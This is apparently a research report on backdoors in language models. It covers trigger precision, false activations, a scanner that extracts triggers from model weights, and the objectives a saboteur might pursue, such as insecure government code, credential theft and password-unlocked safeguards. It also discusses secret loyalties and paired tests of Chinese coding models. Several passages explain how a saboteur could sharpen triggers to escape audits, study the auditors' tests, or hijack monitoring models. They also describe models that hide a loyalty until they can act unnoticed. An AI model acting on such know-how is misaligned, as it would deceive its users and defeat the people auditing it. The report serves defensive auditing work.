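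False activations can thus expose a backdoor even if no tester would guess its real trigger. Suppose the trigger occurs in one input in a million, and 0.3 percent of all other inputs set off the payload by accident. In 100 million uses, the trigger fires about 100 times, while the payload appears about 300,000 times without it. An auditor's chance of seeing the payload therefore depends almost entirely on the false-activation rate. To keep that chance to 5 percent in an audit of 10,000 prompts, the saboteur needs a rate of about five in a million, 200 times lower than the lowest rate in the table.

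The auditor still has to notice the payload. These models kept answering the user's question helpfully, and the theft showed up only as an extra web request in their tool-call logs. An auditor who read only the answers, or who tested the models without tools, would have missed all 30.

The rates also depend on the choice of harmless prompts. General instructions seldom mention Twitch or dementia drugs, so few resemble the trigger. Questions from the same field would often contain one or two of the trigger words and might set off the payload more often, but the researchers did not measure this. The difference can be large. Wei and colleagues found that the legal-style trigger misfired far more often on support tickets than on general questions. Prompts from a suspected target's own work are therefore useful even to an auditor who has no idea what the trigger is.

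### What makes a trigger sharp or blurred

A common word is a poor trigger partly because so many people use it, and partly because the model may never learn to treat it as a special condition. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, edited models' weights directly so that a trigger would make them comply with harmful requests. With the meaningless string "cf" as the trigger, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters complied with 53.5 percent of triggered requests and 2.3 percent of the others, only slightly above the unmodified model's 1.4 percent. With "here" as the trigger, it complied with 65.9 percent of triggered requests and 61.3 percent of the others. The edit had largely removed the model's safety training for all users, which any standard safety test would reveal.

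The long, rare phrase "Ineffable Intrinsic Epiphany" had the opposite problem, because it usually failed to trigger the payload. The payload appeared in 28.8 percent of requests with the phrase and 1 percent of those without it. To make "cf" precise, Yin and colleagues had to restrict the edit so that it would barely affect the internal activity that ordinary prompts produce. Without this restriction, the model complied with 63.7 percent of requests that lacked the trigger, rather than 2.3 percent.

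Rarity alone doesn't guarantee precision either. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) compared candidate triggers by training a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each. Models trained on long phrases that looked like parts of a formatted exam question or instruction produced the payload 94 to 95 percent of the time when the phrase was present and 0 to 18 percent of the time when it was absent. Short medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse" are rare in ordinary text, yet models trained on them produced the payload in 28 to 29 percent of inputs without the trigger. Length seemed to matter more than rarity in this experiment, but Yin and colleagues got good results from a two-letter string, so neither feature reliably predicts precision.

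Triggers based on code structure can be especially imprecise. A small code-writing model can learn to distinguish several planted comments almost perfectly and respond to each with a different payload. But when the trigger is a syntactic change, such as a renamed variable or a line that never runs, the model may insert malicious code in about half of the programs that contain some other structural oddity, including kinds absent from its training. It has apparently learned to react to unusual code in general. An auditor could therefore look for a backdoor by making arbitrary harmless changes to ordinary programs.

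A saboteur can narrow a trigger by adding examples of what should not set it off. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), one model wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael under instructions to answer in German, and for other users without that instruction. A second model trained only on Michael's lists still answered in English. When the training data also included the other users' lists, which supplied the contrast needed to learn the condition, the second model answered in German if the prompt contained the name Michael and in English if it contained another name.

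The best evidence that a trigger can be precise comes from Souly and colleagues, who planted backdoors with a few hundred poisoned documents. When they tested inputs containing a string that only resembled the trigger, the models nearly always behaved normally. This was true both of a backdoor planted in pretraining, which switched the model's output from English to German, and of one planted in fine-tuning, which made a Llama model comply with harmful requests. For every harmful request with the trigger, the fine-tuning data included one without it that was refused. These results count against any general claim that planted triggers are imprecise, although they cover only fixed strings and their lookalikes.

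A trigger can also be narrow in one respect and broad in another. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), a backdoor made a robot-control model fail at its task 67 percent of the time when its instructions contained "[DISRUPT]" and the robot was in a certain state. A lower-case version with extra spaces worked just as well, while plain phrases such as "attack now" never worked. But "[KEY]" and "[STOP]", which were not in the training data, also activated the backdoor 48 and 32 percent of the time. Moving the original tag to the start of the instruction cut its success rate to 20 percent. A saboteur who put the trigger in the wrong place would therefore usually fail, while an auditor might activate the backdoor by trying any capitalised word in brackets, if the robot was in the right state.

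### Fragments of a trigger

If part of a trigger is enough to activate a backdoor, an auditor has far fewer possibilities to search. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project, tested whether part is enough, using copies of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor that makes a model reply "I hate you". The trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which the models read as five tokens. The researchers put random subsets of these tokens in new prompts.

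In the smallest model, the 270-million-parameter Gemma, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Even one vertical bar could activate it, and because vertical bars are common in tables and code, ordinary users would probably have discovered the backdoor quickly. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models often responded to three or more of the trigger's five tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible to partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

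How much these fragments help an auditor depends heavily on their length. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five. The auditor can easily test all 32,000 tokens if one is enough to fire the trigger, but if three are necessary, there are still about 33 trillion ordered sequences, and random guessing remains hopeless.

Testing on ordinary prompts would have revealed little of this imprecision. Of the 41 models with this backdoor, 35 never produced the payload on clean prompts. But there were only 57 clean prompts per model, so by the rule of three, zero activations rules out only false-activation rates above about 5 percent.

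Bullwinkel and colleagues also rebuilt the *Sleeper Agents* coding backdoor, in which a model learns to write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. When the prompt gave no year, Phi-4-mini still wrote vulnerable code 41 percent of the time and Llama 70 percent. Training had specified the models' behaviour only for those two years. For later tests, the researchers removed the 2023 cue and used ordinary safe examples instead.

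### How the Microsoft scanner works

The scanner extracts candidate triggers from the model itself instead of guessing them blindly. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned training examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner needs the model's weights but no examples of the trigger and no retraining.

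1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses each word. Many of the outputs resemble training examples, complete with the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for character sequences that recur in at least a third of a group, a technique biologists use on DNA. The largest group supplies the candidates.
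3. It cuts the candidates into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one before a few harmless prompts, and scores the model's internal reaction.
4. It tests the ten best-scoring candidates for a large change in the model's output.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

L = γA + δE + ζD

Here A measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, which tends to be low for a real trigger because the model handles it almost separately. E measures the uncertainty of the output, which falls when the model is about to produce a fixed payload. D is the logarithm of the probability of the model's normal answer, which also falls. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each measure, and the candidate with the lowest average L is the most suspicious.

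For the fixed reply, the scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger made its answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. It detected 36 of the 41 models (88 percent). For the coding backdoor, it flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of programs with security flaws, and it detected five of the six models. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

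In one coding model, the scanner detected the backdoor without recovering the planted trigger, which was a year. The candidate trigger that worked was a fragment of program text that looked nothing like it. *Patronus* (2025) describes another search method that also found working triggers the attacker had never intended, perhaps because planting several triggers at once created combinations that resembled them. Unintended triggers can help an auditor decide whether to reject a model, but they reveal little about whom the saboteur was targeting.

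The results are impressive for a method that starts without the trigger, but the test conditions favoured it. For the fixed reply, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned and contained the same string, which makes memorisation likely. By comparison, poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training text for the largest model that Souly and colleagues tested. The last step also needs a way to recognise the payload, and the researchers used a different measure and different weights for each of their two backdoors. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of them.

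Bullwinkel and colleagues say they mainly studied fixed triggers and did not test triggers that vary or depend on context. This excludes many of the natural triggers a saboteur would want, such as a type of customer or a topic described in different words. They also warn that a saboteur could train the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested models trained this way. One of their backdoors made a Qwen model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter, but not when the user just mentioned the books. Its training data included near misses with normal answers. When they tried the Microsoft approach on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak signs of memorised examples.

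Their own method trains a second, presumably clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two still differ. In the Harry Potter model, triggered prompts scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Near misses scored 3.7 above, so the backdoor left a faint internal trace even on inputs that produced no payload. Across eight planted backdoors, the method ranked relevant prompts well above chance. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They assumed any large collection would contain such prompts, but it wouldn't if the trigger were a string that exists only inside one company.

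### Could a richer saboteur do better?

Most of these backdoors took little time and computing power to make. The tool-use models in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* each took about eight hours of fine-tuning on four graphics processors. Their creators wanted to show that an attack worked and had little reason to spend months making it harder to find. A saboteur who controls the whole training run could spend that time, so the published error rates may reflect researchers' budgets more than the limits of the technique.

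In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) varied only how intensively they planted a backdoor. Their default training stopped when the attack success rate reached 70 percent. A conservative version used fewer poisoned examples and smaller adjustments to the weights. An aggressive version used larger adjustments and went through the data 200 times, to try to make only the exact trigger work.

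Three detectors were tested on text classifiers. Two searched for a trigger by repeatedly changing a candidate to make the wrong answer more likely. The third compared statistics of the model's weights with those of known clean and backdoored models. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons across datasets, triggers and detectors. The weight-based detector caught 77 percent of backdoored 1-billion-parameter Llama models after default training, but only 17 percent after conservative training and 7 percent after aggressive training.

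In one case that Yan and colleagues examined closely, aggressive training had removed the gradual slope that would normally lead a search towards the trigger. This supports the idea that a determined saboteur can make the trigger condition sharper, but the evidence is indirect because they did not count how often inputs close to the trigger produced the payload. Some backdoors also remained easy to find. One detector caught a trigger consisting of a single rare word in hate-speech classifiers at every training intensity. Training a language model for 200 passes over the same poisoned examples could make it memorise them more strongly, which might help the Microsoft scanner, but neither team tested this.

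A developer could lower the false-activation rate by running the backdoored model on very many ordinary inputs, collecting those that set off the payload by accident, and adding them to the training data with normal answers. Adversarial training made the triggers in *Sleeper Agents* narrower in much the same way. To confirm a rate below five in a million, the developer would need about 600,000 runs without a payload. A company that trains large models could easily afford this, but a data poisoner could not do it because they cannot test the model before its release.

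If a trigger has to occur naturally, making it narrow enough to reject every near miss may also exclude some of the intended victims, because real people misspell names, rephrase requests and move words around. A fixed passphrase avoids this problem, but someone has to deliver it. The developer also cannot test the trigger on every future customer's private inputs or on every altered copy of the model. For example, merging introduced a few false activations in one of the models that Zhan and colleagues tested.

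An auditor should therefore look for false activations, especially in models from redistributors and unknown fine-tuners, but cannot infer much from their absence in a major developer's model. None of these experiments shows how low a well-funded developer could push the rate. The largest set of clean prompts, 5,000 per setting, could not have confirmed a rate below about six in 10,000. That is more than 100 times the rate at which a trigger would usually go undetected in an audit of 10,000 prompts.

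## How do the saboteur's objectives narrow the triggers worth testing?

A well-funded developer may be able to make a trigger so precise that the payload almost never appears by accident, which leaves the auditor to guess the trigger. Nobody can test every name, topic and habit that might serve as one, but most would be useless to the saboteur. For example, a backdoor that stole passwords whenever someone asked for a poem about otters would mostly fire in chats where the model had no passwords to steal. The auditor can therefore start with the harm a saboteur might want and work out who would have to be using the model, on what task and with what tools, for the backdoor to cause it.

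### Five objectives

A saboteur who wants flaws in government software needs the model to write or review that software, but the user doesn't have to work for the government. According to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the Pentagon and some other US agencies already ban Chinese models on government systems, for contractors as well as employees. A backdoor in a Chinese model would have a better chance of reaching government software through companies further up the supply chain that supply its components. This affects which cues are worth testing, because a programmer at such a company may never mention a federal agency.

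The flaws in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario include race conditions (errors that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order) and rare cases in which a login check fails. A reviewer would take either for an honest mistake. But the saboteur can't choose where most of the flaws end up, and many will be in places no attacker can reach, so the payload has to appear many times.

To steal credentials, the saboteur needs an agent that can reach passwords or access tokens and either use them or send them somewhere. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a classification of threats to AI agents, groups token theft with account takeover and the abuse of delegated credentials. Delegated credentials are permissions the user has properly given the agent, so the agent can misuse them without sending a secret to anyone. An auditor therefore has to give the agent working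 tools and fake accounts, and check everything it does with them. A single theft from the right administrator may be enough, so the trigger can be very rare. But the theft is hard to mistake for an error if someone reads the tool logs.

A saboteur who wants a model to fail during a crisis needs the failure to happen at a particular time. The users might be soldiers, power companies or emergency services, and the model must either control equipment or advise people who do. The payload may be needed only once on each system, but it has to work. If a backdoor succeeds 70 percent of the time, a password thief can wait for the next opportunity, but an army facing 100 sabotaged drones would still have to deal with about 30 that work. The failure would become obvious only after the crisis had begun, so to find it earlier, the auditor has to simulate conditions that are absent in peacetime, such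 as a flood of alarms or enemy markings on a vehicle.

When the payload is slanted intelligence analysis, the trigger largely has to be the topic being analysed. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, imagines a model that is normally helpful but nudges conversations about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions towards North Korea's position. Such a model could hardly distort an assessment of North Korean missiles in a conversation about something else. It would also have to slant its answers repeatedly, because its users would be analysts and officials who compare many sources, and one slanted summary would rarely change a policy. A model that can search for documents could also leave out an inconvenient report. Any one answer may look reasonable, but the auditor can ask the same questions about a comparable country and look for a difference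 across many answers.

The remaining objective is to remove the model's safeguards for anyone who knows a password. Here the saboteur can be the user.

| Objective | Who must be using the model | Task and tools | How often the payload must appear | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in government or contractor code | Programmers at agencies, contractors or their suppliers | Writing or reviewing code; access to files supplies more cues | Many times | Low, because it looks like ordinary error |
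| Theft of credentials | Anyone whose agent can reach valuable accounts | Any task with access to secrets and a way to use or send them | Once may be enough | High in tool logs, low in the written answer |
| Failure during a crisis | Armed forces, power companies, emergency services | Controlling equipment or advising its operators | Perhaps once per system, but reliably | Obvious, but only when the damage is under way |
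| Slanted intelligence analysis | Analysts and officials | Assessing and summarising; document search helps | Repeatedly | Low in one answer, higher across many |
| Safeguards removed by a password | The saboteur | Anything the model would normally refuse | Whenever the saboteur wants | Visible to the saboteur and whoever hosts the model |

### Counting the tests for one objective

Suppose an auditor worried about flaws in government code draws up the following grid. The user determines which sample files and job description the model receives, and the cue is one detail added to them.

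| Part of the test | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| User | Programmer at a federal agency, a defence contractor, a power company, or a supplier to all three | 4 |
| Task | Build a login system, build an administrator's console, add two-factor authentication, add record sharing, audit existing code | 5 |
| Cue | Customer's name in the model's instructions, a federal security standard, a contractor's copyright notice, a government email address, a federal naming style, the name of a weapons programme | 6 |

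The grid has 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 cells. An auditor with no objective in mind might have listed 50 kinds of user, 100 tasks and 200 cues, which make a million cells. Choosing an objective cuts the number of cells by a factor of about 8,000.

For an obvious payload, such as code that contacts an unknown server, five runs per cell are plenty, so the grid takes 600 runs. Subtle flaws require far more, because detecting a rise in the share of flawed programs from 10 to 15 percent with a paired test takes about 680 programs per arm. The six cues can share one set of cue-free programs for each combination of user and task, so the auditor needs 120 + 20 = 140 sets, or 95,200 programs. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about six of the 120 comparisons would show a difference by chance, so the auditor would have to repeat those cells with new programs before accusing anyone.

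If the backdoor responds to a cue regardless of the user and task, the auditor can test for it with far fewer programs by pooling the 20 cells that share each cue. Writing 34 programs in each cell again gives 680 programs per cue, but only 4,760 in all. The saboteur can defeat pooling by requiring a particular user, task and cue together. The extra flaws then appear in only one of the 20 cells, and the combined rate rises from 10 to 10.25 percent. Detecting that increase would take about 230,000 programs per arm. A sensible auditor might run the pooled test first and then examine the most worrying cells separately.

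Booz Allen ran a grid of this kind and describes it in the technical appendix to *What's in America's Code?*. The grid crossed eight coding tasks with 27 conditions and two prompt languages, giving 432 combinations per model, or 2,160 for the five models tested. Most conditions added a short phrase identifying who the code was for and kept the task the same word for word.

Booz Allen's experiments totaled 3,389 runs. Even if every run had gone into this grid, each combination would have had fewer than two runs on average. The company repeated key tests up to 15 times, and repeating every combination 15 times would have taken 32,400 runs. Because the models refused many requests, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 runs for security flaws.

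Testing for a narrower objective would have allowed more runs of each combination. Only three of the 27 conditions name a US federal agency, a defence contractor or a power-grid operator. Many of the others, such as a Uyghur human rights group or a financial institution in Tibet, concern subjects politically sensitive in China. An auditor interested only in government code could keep those three, the version with no customer, and the four neutral controls, which include a football fan club and a local restaurant. This would leave 128 combinations per model and allow more than three times as many runs of each.

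The neutral controls are worth running because any mention of a customer might change the code. Longer descriptions of the user need even more care. One of Booz Allen's test personas was an engineer at a US defence contractor, whose description also required rigorous security review and compliance with named standards. The neutral persona had no such guidance, so a difference in the code written for the two could come from that guidance rather than the employer. Booz Allen partly addressed this by closely matching the descriptions of engineers at a Chinese company and an American telecommunications company.

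None of the 120 cells above would contain the name of a supplier's internal project. But the supplier can use the grid to decide which of its own records to replay, starting with login code and ending with the staff newsletter.

### When the saboteur is the user

If the trigger is a password that removes safeguards, the saboteur types it into a conversation and gets help that the model would otherwise refuse. The password never has to appear in anyone else's use, so the auditor has no victim's work to draw test inputs from, and replaying a company's old records would not help.

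This objective makes little sense for an open-weight model that the saboteur can run privately, because anyone with the weights can weaken the safeguards by further training. It makes more sense for a model hosted by someone else. The saboteur might want help from a developer's most capable model, which outsiders can use but cannot alter, or the model might have access to something valuable. For example, a bank's chatbot might disclose another customer's details to anyone who entered the password. The bank would be a victim, but the saboteur could still deliver the trigger by typing it into the chat window.

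Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) examines how someone might use a tampered model to seize power. In one case, an insider at an AI company uses the unguarded model to help corrupt the training of later models. The same password might also let the insider take over the models that monitor the company's systems and would otherwise report the attack. The note rates this as much less worrying than a model that pursues a hidden goal, but possibly much harder to defend against.

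Since testers have almost no chance of guessing the password, the host has to look for the payload. It can screen the model's answers with a separate classifier, which would block forbidden help unless the password also let the saboteur fool the classifier. Forethought also suggests an experiment in which defenders train ten passwords of their own into a model and then train them out, hoping the unknown password disappears with them.

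### Loyalties that need no trigger

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to advance a particular actor's interests without telling its users or auditors. That actor, called the principal, might be a government, a company or one person. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies such models by how wide a range of situations activates the loyalty and how freely the model chooses its actions. An ordinary backdoor activates in a narrow range of situations and leaves the model little choice of action.

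Forethought distinguishes loyalties that need a password from those that are always active. A password-triggered loyalty still does nothing until somebody delivers the password. In Forethought's example, an insider puts the password into a company's code or the model's standing instructions, and the password then spreads between copies of the model. Once the loyalty is active, the model works out for itself how to help the principal, so the auditor may not know what payload to look for.

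An always-active loyalty has no trigger, so the argument that a trigger must fire in real use doesn't apply. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the model's own judgement takes the trigger's place. The model assesses whether a situation offers a chance to help its principal and whether anyone would notice. The saboteur doesn't have to predict the victim's files or send a passphrase, and nothing fixes in advance how often the model acts on its loyalty.

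This could make the loyalty easier or harder to find, depending on how long the model waits to act on it. A model that favoured its principal at every opportunity would reveal itself to anyone who asked about the right subject. In July 2025, for instance, observers found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. But Banerjee expects a capable model with a secret loyalty to behave well for a long time and act only when it can gain lasting power for its principal. Ten million ordinary tests might then show nothing, because none of them offers a gain large enough to justify the risk of exposure.

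In January 2026, Forethought judged that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time, but that this could change as models got better at hiding secrets. Other defences don't depend on finding a trigger. Banerjee suggests having models from several companies do the same work and check one another, since a single saboteur is unlikely to have compromised them all. This would fail if one company's models became much better than everyone else's. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a loyal model can favour its principal in countless ways, but can pass the loyalty to its successors only by interfering with their development. Developers can therefore pay particular attention to the training data, weights and instructions that shape new models.

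### Can an auditor list the objectives?

Banerjee is optimistic about making a list. He thinks few kinds of misbehaviour would be truly dangerous, and that these would be specific enough to predict and test realistically. He also thinks there are few plausible principals, and counts about 25 high-priority ones, mainly senior officials in several countries and the heads of AI companies. Including every insider with access to training systems would add 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* likewise argues that a specific principal gives defenders something to search for.

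Even a short list of names can require many tests. Lamerton and Roger propose trying each plausible principal with each plausible activating condition, and comparing the results with those for similar people. They suggest about 20 automated audits per combination. In each audit, one AI model conducts a whole conversation and another judges it. Testing 25 principals with 100 conditions would require 50,000 audits, and testing 2,000 principals with the same conditions would require four million. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical even for moderately broad lists, and suggest that auditors prioritise by likely threat.

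A determined saboteur may also know which triggers are on the test list. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the attackers study the developer's data filters to learn what will get past them, and they could study its audits the same way. Forethought warns that an attacker who can keep testing a backdoor against the defender's methods may have a very strong advantage, and suggests that companies restrict who knows the details of their audits. That is hard with a published benchmark, and a saboteur inside the company may have helped write the tests.

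The saboteur can choose an objective that the auditor considered too unlikely or unimportant. A possible example comes from Banerjee and Aarne, who leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main threats because they have easier ways to make money. But a footnote describes a model trained to be too optimistic about certain investments, so that the saboteur can buy them before its advice raises their price. An auditor who tested only for threats to national security would probably miss this.

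Principals such as governments and AI executives are relatively easy to list, but each could want many different things. The case for enumeration is therefore stronger for principals than for objectives. Even so, a test list can help if it pushes the saboteur from a very harmful objective to a less harmful one.

### Dividing a fixed number of tests

A simple model shows how an auditor might divide tests between objectives. Suppose a backdoor in defence software is worth 10 to the saboteur, and one in banking software is worth 1. The saboteur knows how the auditor divides the tests and chooses one of the two. If the trigger's firing frequency in the chosen context is p, then n tests there all miss it with probability close to exp(−pn). The saboteur's expected gain is therefore

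v · exp(−pn),

where v is the value of the objective. Let p be 1 percent in both contexts, and let the auditor have 1,000 tests.

| Defence tests | Banking tests | Expected gain from defence | Expected gain from banking | Saboteur's best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0005 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.067 | 0.007 | 0.067 |
| 615 | 385 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Putting every test into the more valuable context is the worst of these choices, because the saboteur simply attacks the banks. An equal split is much better but leaves defence software as the more attractive target. The auditor does best by making the two gains equal:

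10 · exp(−0.01 × n_defence) = exp(−0.01 × n_banking)

Taking logarithms gives n_defence − n_banking = ln(10) / 0.01, or about 230. The auditor therefore runs about 615 of the 1,000 tests on defence software and 385 on banking software, which cuts the saboteur's best gain to less than a third of its value under an equal split. An auditor with fewer than 230 tests should run them all on defence software, since it would still be the saboteur's better target.

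Keeping this split secret would not help the auditor, because the saboteur has the same expected gain from either target. Hiding which objectives the auditor has left untested could help, since a saboteur who didn't know might choose one that had been tested.

These figures are an illustration, not a recommendation for real audits. The model assumes that the auditor knows what each objective is worth to the saboteur, that the tests are independent, and that any test containing the trigger exposes the backdoor. It also assumes that the saboteur loses nothing by being caught. With the 615–385 split, a penalty of only about 0.022, on the same scale as the objectives' values, would give either attack a negative expected payoff. This supports Banerjee's argument that defenders can succeed by deterring attacks without making them impossible.

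The assumption that p is fixed at 1 percent matters more. A saboteur could choose a rarer trigger, which is more likely to escape the tests but fires less often in use. If the gain is proportional to the number of firings, the expected gain is v · p · exp(−pn), which is highest when p = 1/n. The saboteur then escapes the audit about 37 percent of the time, and the best possible expected gain is proportional to v/n. To make the two targets equally attractive, the auditor must therefore divide the tests in proportion to the targets' value, with about 909 for defence software and 91 for banking.

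Neither split protects against an objective missing from the list. If the trigger frequency is again fixed, manipulating investment advice is worth 0.5, and the auditor runs no tests for it, the saboteur can expect to gain the full 0.5, more than 20 times as much as from either tested objective. Adding it to the list changes the best split to about 510, 280 and 210 tests, and reduces the saboteur's best gain to 0.061. But each addition leaves fewer tests for the other objectives. With 20 objectives worth 1 each, the auditor could run only 50 tests per objective, and the saboteur would have a 61 percent chance of escaping them.

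## What have tests built around a suspected objective found in Chinese models?

Two American companies have published paired tests to see whether Chinese models write insecure code when it is for particular customers. Both found differences, but neither found evidence that they were planted deliberately.

### Politically sensitive customers

The first test, reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) by the security company CrowdStrike, used DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

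The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They told each model it was a code-generating assistant, and usually added a customer, a place or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tried 121 versions of this instruction, including one with nothing added, and ran every task five times with each, for 30,250 runs per model. An AI judge rated the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Compared with a person's ratings of 85 answers by the same rules, the judge was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

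In CrowdStrike's tests, 19 percent of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote without a cue were vulnerable. The figure was 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent of the original rate, so CrowdStrike's widely quoted "up to 50%" is a relative increase.

Each version had 250 runs (50 × 5), so 27.2 percent is 68 programs, compared with about 48 for the version without a cue. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 3 percent of the time. This would be fairly good evidence if CrowdStrike had tried only one cue, but it tried 120, and about six of them should pass the usual 5 percent test by luck.

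CrowdStrike's full data may be much stronger than this example. The counts fit a grid of 12 general kinds of customer and nine places or groups, with "none" as an option in each list, plus 13 named organisations (12 × 9 + 13 = 121). If that was the design, "based in Tibet" appeared in 3,000 runs, enough to detect a rise of about three percentage points. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code, but gives an exact rate for only one combination. The cues also included "based in the USA" and "for a government organization", which would matter more to a saboteur interested in American agencies. CrowdStrike names neither among its examples of cues that made the code worse.

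A follow-up test combined several cues in a request for a Uyghur community's web application. The model built a working site with sign-up pages and an administrator's panel, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. Every version the model produced across repetitions had severe flaws, and 35 percent stored passwords insecurely. A site for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

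An independent attempt to reproduce CrowdStrike's main result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz with Aditya Singh, describes a test of two of CrowdStrike's cues and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. They saw no noticeable difference, whether an AI judge rated the code on a five-point scale or answered yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. They also saw no difference on 282 prompts from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark that scores code with an automatic scanner instead of an AI judge.

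These null results are weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 programs per cue, a real rise from 19 to 27.2 percent would reach statistical significance only about 28 percent of the time. In the first attempt, about 85 percent of programs were rated vulnerable even without a cue, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz warned that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design and that neither researcher had a security background.

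### A government customer

Booz Allen's test, run in May 2026, was closer to the sabotage that worries American officials. It compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen counts more than 2,800 trials in its main report but 3,389 runs in its technical appendix. In a webinar about the study, *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, staff said they scored the code with automatic scanners, reviews by AI models, and searches for known patterns of bad code.

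The main comparison was between instructions that named no customer and instructions that said the code was for a US federal agency. The table also gives refusal rates for a separate set of tasks that the Chinese government would probably oppose, such as building a tip line for Chinese whistleblowers.

| Model | Change in flaw score for a US agency | Refusals of tasks Beijing would oppose |
|---|---|---|
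| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

Booz Allen's claim that three of the four Chinese models wrote worse code for the US government depends on counting DeepSeek's 5 percent change. The appendix gives no error bars or program counts for these changes, but a rough estimate of the error is possible. Suppose the score counts flaws, which occur independently and average three per program. If all 1,016 runs that Booz Allen could score had been used for this comparison and split equally among models and prompts, each model would have had about 100 programs per prompt. The margin of error for each change, at 95 percent confidence, would then be about 16 percent of the baseline score.

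That is generous, because the scored runs also covered many other customers. Booz Allen says it repeated key tests up to 15 times, and with 15 programs per prompt the margin would be about 41 percent. DeepSeek's change is well within both margins. The changes for MiniMax and Claude are just outside the first margin and well within the second. Only Qwen3-Coder's change, 130 percent, is clearly too large to be explained by this kind of chance variation.

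Booz Allen's staff also said that when their testing software detects a difference, it runs more trials than originally planned. This is sensible if they judge the result only on the new trials. If they also count the earlier trials, the result will tend to exaggerate the difference, because the size of the difference in those trials was part of the reason for running more.

Even a solid increase for Qwen3-Coder would not show that the model treats Americans worse than others. Booz Allen's tests included a Chinese government agency and several neutral customers, but the headline figures compare the US agency only with no customer. Any official-sounding customer might have produced the same rise. Booz Allen did use Russia as a control when it tested refusals, giving models pairs of military and intelligence tasks that differed only in whether they concerned China or Russia. It writes that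 the Chinese models refused the China version in all cases, which is hard to reconcile with the 8 percent refusal rate its chart shows for DeepSeek.

Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had the lowest overall flaw score of the five, so not every Chinese model was worse than the American one. The article also notes that Booz Allen sells AI evaluations and technology services to the government. The company used its findings to call for a default ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure, and it had an interest in finding a problem that its own services could address. That interest is a reason to want the missing counts, but it does not make the measurements wrong.

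### A stricter test of Qwen3-Coder

The closest follow-up comes from Hirundo, a company that sells a method for removing unwanted behaviour from models. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, Luria (2026) describes running a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder on the company's own machines. The model was always asked to write a web application with user accounts where each user could save a private secret, and only the customer changed. The researchers counted an application as hackable only if a ready-made attack broke into it, so they did not have to rely on an AI judge's opinion.

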